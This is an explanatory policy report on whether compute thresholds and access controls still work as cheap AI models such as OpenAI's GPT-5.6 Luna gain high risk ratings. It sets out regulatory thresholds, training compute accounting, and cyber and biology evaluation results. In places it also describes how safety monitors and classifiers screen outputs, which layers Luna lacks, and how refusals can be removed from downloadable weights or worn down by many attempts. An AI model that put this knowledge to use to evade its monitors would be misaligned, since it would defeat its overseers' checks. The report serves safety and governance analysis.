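# Do compute thresholds and access controls still work when small, cheap AI models become dangerous?

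## Compute thresholds, capability tiers and access controls

Compute thresholds and access controls are two of the main tools that governments and companies use to contain dangerous AI models. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. An access control limits who may use a model or what it will do for them. Both tools suit a world where the most dangerous models are also the largest and most expensive, and a handful of companies keep them on their own computers.

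By 2026 that picture was becoming less clear. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family the same "High" risk rating as its flagship, the most capable model it had released. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these trail the best closed models by months. Whether the controls still work depends on what each one measures or restricts. People also use "compute" and "small" to mean several things.

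### Counting training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The text is split into tokens, which are often a little shorter than a word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

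A rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

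Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these, N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Using all 671 billion would count computation that the chips never did and give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

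Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed achieved. For Nvidia's H100, a common chip, the Commission lists a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and half of that in practice. At the practical rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

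Compute appeals to regulators largely because a developer knows the figure roughly before training starts, an outsider can check it afterwards, and a university group will not cross the threshold by accident. Nobody can measure a model's dangerousness as easily. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, recommends a threshold for these reasons, but only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", because compute is an imprecise guide to harm and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

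Training compute doesn't include inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer users. One answer takes a tiny amount compared with the training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the compute used in training. None of the thresholds below is based on inference compute.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union has the lowest compute threshold that triggers heavy duties. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses "systemic risk", once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training begins. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce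 risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines that hold it. Lighter duties start at around 10^23 FLOP and consist of technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

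The European compute threshold creates a presumption that can be overridden in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is far from the most advanced, but the provider bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on its safeguards. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. European law can therefore cover a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous, but the capability standard limits this route. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A small model that equals last year's flagship could be just as dangerous and still fall short of the standard, because the most advanced models have since improved. Designation would then have to rest on the model's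 impact, such as how widely people use it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Every developer with a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require a licence or set a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

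New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way, but its duties begin only on 1 January 2027. The version signed in December 2025 applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. All frontier developers will have to publish a report on each new model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers will have extra duties, including publishing summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

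The revenue test matters for cheap models because even if a small company managed to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would have to do little more than file the basic report.

Congress has not passed a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first one anywhere. It required reports to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. His own order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

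### Which computation counts

Two developers can do the same work and report different compute totals, depending on what they count. Research estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long main pass over the data. California also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. The EU counts cumulative compute, including compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The EU total excludes failed experiments and safety tests.

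The exclusion that matters most for small models concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The European Commission lets the developer leave out the computation used to train the stronger "parent" model. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a parent with 500 billion active parameters. It then uses the parent to generate a trillion tokens, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 FLOP in total, and trains a student on them for another 6 × 10^24. The student's official total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the 10^25 threshold, even though the student could not exist without a parent trained with five times the threshold amount.

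Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for the opposite rule, which would count everything a developer spends on a project, including the parent model. They argue that a narrower count would encourage developers to move expensive work into exempt categories. They also use DeepSeek-V3 as their example. Its developer put the direct cost at under $6 million, but that figure left out the stronger model whose outputs had improved it. They would still exempt resources that a developer gets free from someone else, since the cost behind them is often impossible to trace, so a student of another company's downloadable model would look cheap under either rule.

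The European guidelines may partly close the gap for a company that distils its own flagship model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. On a broad reading, the smaller model would carry the same duties as the flagship, but the guidelines do not settle the point. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's law as first signed expressly covered a distilled model whose computation cost more than $5 million. The later amendments to that law were modelled on California's, which has no such clause.

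### Capability tiers

Companies sort their own models into capability tiers, which are risk levels that a developer assigns after testing what a model can do, regardless of what the model cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, and applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

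| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, to "novice" actors. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the help must be of a kind "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". | The model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent in the class of anthrax or smallpox. Or, with tools and equipment attached, it can complete "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for "a regulated or novel biological threat" with no human stepping in. |
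| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It may do so by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or through automated "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". | The model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", across "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". Or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user supplies only "a high level desired goal". |

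A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker does not yet know about. A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before release, and security against theft of the model. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model to reach Critical, and its rating was for cyber. OpenAI was still using the framework's 2025 wording then, though it had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

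The biological test in OpenAI's framework uses a 2021 baseline, from before capable chatbots existed, so a model does not lose its High rating just because a dozen others now offer the same help. Europe's standard moves with the frontier, which is one reason a cheap model can be rated High by OpenAI but get no special treatment under European law.

Anthropic uses a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2, the higher level, concerns new weapons. The company treats Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model it released in October 2026, as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2, and gives it automated filters to match. It based that judgement on automated tests alone, without the trials with human experts and participants that it may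 run on frontier models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines separate Critical Capability Levels for fields such as cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction.

Developers define these tiers, run the tests and judge the results. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still decides what the framework contains, including where the High tier begins.

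### Kinds of access control

OpenAI used most kinds of access control when it released Astra. It held the model back while it strengthened its protections, then released it in stages. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes opening the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Such programmes depend on checking who the user is. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

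Other controls apply to individual requests. Developers train models to refuse harmful ones. When tested with requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because models sometimes fail to refuse, companies also use classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and can block them, and they review accounts afterwards.

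Governments can also control access to models. The European Commission can restrict a model in the European market, and governments can apply export rules. A US rule in 2025 briefly extended export rules to the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Under the foreign availability test in export law, a control has lost its purpose if buyers can get the product from other countries anyway.

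Nearly all of this depends on the weights staying on computers the developer controls, so the frameworks combine limits on users with security against theft.

### Four meanings of "small and inexpensive"

A model can be cheap to train, have few parameters, cost little per use, or be free to download. Several of these properties often occur together, but they can weaken different controls.

Better algorithms, better data or distillation can make a model cheap enough to train that it falls below a compute threshold. Regulators will then miss it unless somebody tests it and, in Europe, the Commission designates it. A low training cost does not affect access controls, because a developer that keeps the weights can filter and monitor a cheap model exactly as it would an expensive one.

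In this report, a small model is one with few parameters, regardless of how much compute its training took. One of the European Commission's own examples is a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. That is more compute than the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took, though the model is less than a sixth of the size. But by the 6ND formula, a model with 8 billion parameters would need over 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so models of that size will in practice fall below every threshold that carries heavy duties. Small models also run on modest hardware. Eight billion parameters at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. This weakens the hope that a scarcity of chips, or export controls on them, will stop people from running a model once they have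 it.

When a model is cheap to use, the compute threshold still applies and the developer still has control, but that control is harder to maintain. An attacker can afford many more attempts, and can run a weaker model hundreds of times on a task where a stronger one might succeed at once. Monitoring also reduces the developer's margin. OpenAI reported that its internal monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a cheap model needs a monitor as capable as the flagship's, the share will probably be higher.

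Access controls are almost entirely ineffective for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer's classifiers do not run on the user's machine, there is no account to check, and a user with modest skills can train the refusals away. Compute thresholds still apply. Europe exempts open-source models from some of the lighter duties, but the exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. However, these duties fall on the original provider. Someone who modifies a downloaded copy becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less.

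For downloadable models, much depends on timing. Capability lag is the time one class of model, such as open-weight models, takes to match the performance of another, such as closed models. Researchers often measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Lead time is the period when a dangerous capability exists but is not yet widely available, during which defenders can repair software or stock vaccines. A general lag of some months does not guarantee the same lead time for every dangerous skill.

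A model that is both cheap to train and free to download is hard to regulate under any of the rules above. No American threshold covers it. The European Commission could designate it, but would probably find the dangerous capability only after release, when people have already downloaded copies.

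## How OpenAI's cheapest model came to be rated High

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, at first only to a small group of partners, and released them to the public on 9 July. The family has a flagship called Sol, a cheaper everyday model called Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives these prices per million tokens:

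| Model | Text the user sends | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $30 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $6 |

A user can buy five answers from Luna for the price of one equally long answer from Sol. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release, treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None reached High in self-improvement or Critical in any category. OpenAI added that "smaller and faster members of a model family" had never before received a High rating in any category.

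OpenAI calls Terra and Luna smaller models but doesn't publish parameter counts or training compute for any model in the family. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Luna is above or below Europe's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and they can't infer its training compute from the low price of using it.

### The earlier rating of GPT-5.5 Instant

Two months earlier, OpenAI had given a High rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's quick-reply model, which many people would have called a light model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, describes it as the first Instant model that the company treated as High in both domains.

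This seems to contradict the claim about Luna and Terra, but the two statements can both be true if "Instant" describes how long a model reasons, not how large it is. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Instant at low reasoning effort, so it reasoned only briefly before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the August update to Sol and Luna, supports this reading. It records that the new Luna beat GPT-5.5 Instant on tests of health advice "despite its smaller size".

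OpenAI based the May rating on the model's peak performance. It ran the cyber tests at a much higher reasoning effort than ChatGPT users would get, and found that GPT-5.5 Instant closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which already had a High rating. The biology evidence was weaker, but OpenAI still applied the High safeguards. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the typical expert on a virology test but fell short of the expert baseline on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. It passed a fourth test only when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers.

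### What Luna did on the cyber tests

OpenAI used two tests to judge whether the GPT-5.6 models were High in cybersecurity. One was a set of 63 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or crack a program or a cipher, to recover a hidden string of text. The model works on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. All three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, passed the High threshold. Sol solved the most tasks, at 96.7%, followed by Terra, GPT-5.5, Luna and GPT-5.4.

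OpenAI picked the 63 tasks because GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February, rarely solved them. This biases the test slightly against GPT-5.3-Codex and probably against its near relatives, including GPT-5.4, released a month later. Luna's lead over GPT-5.4 may therefore come partly from the task selection.

The other test, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. The score is the model's average success rate over three attempts. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges and found that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier generations.

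ExploitGym is a better measure of Luna's cyber ability, although OpenAI set no risk threshold for this benchmark. Its 869 challenges cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each challenge supplies a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must turn these into a working exploit that runs code it has no permission to run, and partial progress earns no credit. Luna scored about the same as GPT-5.4 and Terra about the same as GPT-5.5, while Sol beat both. All three improved when allowed to reason for longer. The order matches the capture-the-flag results, even though ExploitGym's tasks, unlike those, were not chosen because an older OpenAI model had failed them. In cyber, Luna was therefore about as capable as GPT-5.4, a flagship four months older.

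The August version of Luna's rating rests on weaker evidence. The model passed the threshold on the capture-the-flag tasks but fell below it on CVE-Bench. OpenAI also tested it on a cyber range, a set of 13 scenarios in which the model has to plan and carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model | Scenarios passed |
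|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 8 of 13 |

Every model in this table is rated High for cyber, and Luna has the lowest score, though it is only one scenario behind GPT-5.4, which is too small a gap to support a strong conclusion. But in May, OpenAI wrote that "excelling on all three evaluations is necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, referring to capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench and the cyber range. The August Luna did not excel on all three. Either OpenAI had relaxed the rule, or it was unsure and chose the more cautious rating. The second seems more likely, since the July version was already rated High and removing the rating would have meant removing safeguards.

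The cyber range results also bear on the worry that attackers will make up for a weak model by running it many times. For attempts of equal length, five with Luna cost the same as one with Sol. If Luna succeeded 20% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, which is better than a single attempt by a model with a 50% success rate. But Luna failed 16 times in a row on each of five scenarios, so repetition did not help it there. Those tasks may still be within its reach, because 16 straight failures are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt. An attacker who made a few hundred attempts might succeed if nobody detected the early failures.

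### What the biology tests measured

A High rating in biology depends on whether a model could help novices. OpenAI assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, so it compared the models with working scientists on four tests of that knowledge.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score, July |
|---|---|---|---|
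| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, some with images; the model must pick every true statement and no false one | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 published procedures with a serious error to fix | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on obscure practical points | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on 52 unpublished procedures, with errors added | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

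The threshold on three of the tests is the score of an expert at or near the 80th percentile. OpenAI took the virology threshold from a study of 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. It set the other two by testing 19 PhD scientists on ProtocolQA and 12 on TroubleshootingBench. The threshold on the tacit-knowledge test, 80%, is the score of someone who always gives the experts' most common answer.

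The GPT-5.6 models scored above the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat them as High as a precaution. It said that laboratory studies with human participants might still change this decision. It also suspected that two of those three tests were saturated, meaning that the models now do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

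The tacit-knowledge scores support that suspicion. Terra beat Sol in July, and in August Luna beat Sol, with 82.97%. Luna is unlikely to have more practical laboratory knowledge than Sol, the flagship. The scores are also higher because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating models that could have answered. On this test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% without the adjustment and 83.8% with it. A model could therefore pass the 80% threshold partly by refusing more questions.

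None of this makes the High rating wrong. The August Luna passed both the virology test and TroubleshootingBench. The virology result is far above the expert threshold, and TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that no model can have read online. These results show that a cheap model can answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most specialists, but they don't show that a novice with Luna's answers could do the lab work needed to make a weapon.

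### The tests that only Sol took

OpenAI ruled out a Critical rating for Luna without giving it the hardest tests. In cybersecurity, it had the larger Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found promising leads and some building blocks of an exploit but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI reasoned that since Terra and Luna are smaller than Sol and did worse on the easier tests, they wouldn't reach Critical either.

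That argument is sound as long as the ranking of the three models holds, and in cyber it held on both the capture-the-flag tasks and ExploitGym. OpenAI likewise reports only Sol's scores on its Critical biology tests. Sol fell well short on two of them. It picked the right protein to bind a target in 7.6% of cases, against a threshold of 30%, and its DNA designs beat those of a free design program 13.7% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. Sol came closer on the third test, predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package their contents, where it scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600.

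The outside organisations that measured the family's dangerous abilities also tested Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Irregular, a security company, had Sol look for unknown flaws in current products, and it solved 19 of 197 challenges. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Sol carry out a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

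Almost all the evidence on Luna's dangerous abilities therefore comes from OpenAI, mostly from its tests for the High threshold. That is probably enough to decide whether to put safeguards on Luna, but there is very little evidence on how much Luna would add to the abilities of a real criminal group.

### Luna's lighter safeguards

Luna has the same rating as Sol and Terra but fewer protections. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities, and the main difference is a new system of activation classifiers, which Luna lacks. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it works on an answer. An activation classifier scans them for patterns that tend to come before harmful output. When it finds one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train and tune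 a classifier separately for each model because the patterns differ between models.

Luna does have the older system, which OpenAI uses for all three models. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which reasons about whether the answer is too dangerous and can block it. Sol and Terra also use activation classifiers for that first step, so a dangerous conversation that the fast classifier misses may still reach the second model, which won't happen on Luna.

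How much this matters depends on how well the other layers work. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives only one set of figures for the whole model family, so they don't show how much protection Luna loses. Without any monitoring, Luna refused about as reliably as Sol. It gave a safe response to 94.6% of the most serious biology prompts, compared with 94.3% for Sol, and did slightly better on both sets of cyber prompts.

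GPT-5.5 Instant had been much weaker in this respect. On the hardest artificial prompts about biology, it responded safely only 48.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Adding the automated monitors raised these rates to 92.3% and 94.9%. A lighter model can therefore be nearly as safe as the flagship but depend far more on monitors outside the model, which would be lost if the weights leaked.

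### How quickly cheaper models reach the flagship's rating

In July 2025, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. GPT-5, the flagship released that August, received the same rating. The first High rating in cybersecurity went to GPT-5.3-Codex, which an article on the *GPT-5.4 System Card* dates to February 2026. The first Critical rating went to GPT-6 Astra, whose safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, is dated 3 September 2026.

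Cheaper models have since reached each of these levels. The latest is GPT-6.1 Terra, which meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and costs less than GPT-5.6 Terra, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Rating | First leading model | Cheaper model with the same rating | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 11 months |
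| High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 5 months |
| Critical, cyber | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | under 8 weeks |

The delay in this table falls from 11 months to two, but the numbers aren't enough to establish a trend. Terra is the middle model of its family and Luna the cheapest, so the last row compares different things. The delay to Luna shrinks to four months if it is measured from GPT-5.4, the first general-purpose model with High cyber safeguards, rather than from GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialist coding model. Counting GPT-5.5 Instant as a cheaper model would shorten both of the High delays by a further two months. The dates also follow OpenAI's release calendar, so a model can have an ability for months before the company names and rates it.

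Still, OpenAI released the model in the last row to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users less than eight weeks after Astra's safety report. Astra had the same cyber rating, but OpenAI had released it only in stages. The new model cost less than GPT-5.6 Terra, which had cost half as much as Sol, a model that was not rated Critical.

Performance on ordinary tasks has moved in the same direction. OpenAI said in June that GPT-5.6 Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. In September it released GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna, both now positioned below Astra, at API prices 50% lower. *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of factual accuracy at about one-hundredth of the cost, two and a half months after GPT-5.6 Sol's public release. Factual accuracy is not a dangerous skill,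 and a hundredfold saving on one test may not carry over to writing exploits. The gain was much smaller on AutomationBench, which tests office work across many software tools. There, the new Luna scored 5.4 percentage points higher than the old one and cost 58% less per task.

Google's cheaper models have also moved close to the frontier. When OpenAI published benchmark comparisons for Astra, the Google model it included was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, notes that Astra beat both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on most of the tests.

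### Where cheaper models stay behind

The cheaper OpenAI models have lagged most in long attacks. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 Instant "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than GPT-5.5 Thinking and attributed this to poor performance on long tasks. The August Luna showed a similar weakness. Sol passed three of the five cyber-range scenarios that Luna failed, and those three required reverse-engineering a program, getting past software that detects intruders, or using credentials stolen from one system to get into the next. A model that answers single questions at an expert level can still fail partway through a long operation. This matters a great deal for cyberattacks because OpenAI expects that serious harm would take dozens or hundreds of steps.

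Anthropic's models are the clearest evidence that a cheaper model doesn't always have the flagship's abilities. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 performed well below Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's biology ratings look more like OpenAI's, since even the small Haiku 5.5 is rated CB-1.

Part of the difference between companies may come from what each trains its cheaper models to do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained both with methods similar to Astra's, to bring Astra's advances in coding and computer use to cheaper models. Attackers need those skills too. A developer that wanted a cheap model to be good at office work but poor at breaking into networks could try leaving out the training that helps most with attacks, though much of what makes a model good at finding and fixing bugs also makes it good at exploiting them.

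## The view that thresholds and access controls are losing force

Two years before OpenAI rated Luna High, the computer scientist Sara Hooker warned that capable small models would fall below compute thresholds. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. The group published a shorter version for policymakers the same month, *The Limits of Thresholds* (Cohere, 2024). Cohere had a stake in the outcome, since its own models would have to meet such rules if they grew large enough.

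By 2026 other critics were making a similar complaint about access controls, arguing that restricting a model does little good once attackers can download an equivalent. Their reason differs from the objection to compute thresholds, which is that training compute picks out the wrong models.

### The argument against compute thresholds

1. A model's risk depends on what it can do.
2. Training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, because developers can also gain ability from better data, better training methods and more inference compute.
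3. A threshold fixed at one number will therefore miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones.

Cohere doubts even that more capable models are riskier. Its primer compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage can be found in a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* describes a lightweight program for detecting benefits fraud whose false accusations led to debt collection, broken families and suicides. Small systems can do grave harm, but that is a poor objection to thresholds aimed at weapons and cyberattacks, where the attacker chooses how to use the model and lacks only the ability to cause harm. The objection would apply equally to testing what models can do.

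Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of more than 5,000 models, found that the size needed for a competitive score had fallen as much as tenfold in a year.

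These figures measure parameters, but legal thresholds are based on training compute, and a small model can use more of it than a larger one. Developers probably achieved part of the improvement by using more training compute, which a threshold would have counted.

Techniques applied after training are a more serious problem, because thresholds count little or none of the compute they use. A user can sample many answers and keep the best, let the model reason step by step, connect it to a search engine, or add long material to the prompt, such as whole books or sensitive biological data that the model never saw in training. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these methods bring gains of 5 to 20 times. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).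 Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training* (2026), identified four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

Large models benefit from most of these techniques too, so the models with the most training compute may still be the most capable at any given moment. But a fixed amount of compute produces more capable models over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, separates "frontier targets", such as tracking the most advanced models, from "fixed-capability targets", such as stopping a novice from engineering smallpox. The level of AI ability relevant to the smallpox target gets cheaper to reproduce every year, so the case against a fixed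 threshold is much stronger there than for tracking the frontier.

How long a threshold lasts depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If a dangerous ability first appears at that level and the compute needed for it then falls by a factor of f each year, that compute will reach Europe's 10^25 threshold after log(100)/log(f) years. This is about four years if f is 3 and two years if f is 10. It would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in half that time.

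A regulator would still have to choose a number, and Hooker argues that nobody has justified one. Scaling laws, the formulas researchers use to forecast the effect of more compute, have reliably predicted only how well a model continues a piece of text. They are much worse at predicting particular skills, and they are often based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker acknowledges that code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Cyberattacks depend heavily on code, so her objection may be weaker for cyber than for biology.

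Her clearest example of a threshold catching the wrong model is xTrimoPGLM, which exceeded the Biden order's limit for biological models by a factor of six but did not appear to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. General thresholds will also catch more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes, he said it would reach developers of less capable models, who could not absorb the costs as easily as richer rivals.

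There is less evidence of dangerous models below the thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Distributed training could undermine the monitoring by spreading the work over many small sites. This helps a developer hide a training run, but it does less to help the developer stay under a legal limit because it doesn't reduce the compute used. Hooker's small models did well on general benchmarks, but that doesn't show that they could help with an attack. Luna may be a dangerous model trained below the threshold, but OpenAI hasn't published its training compute.

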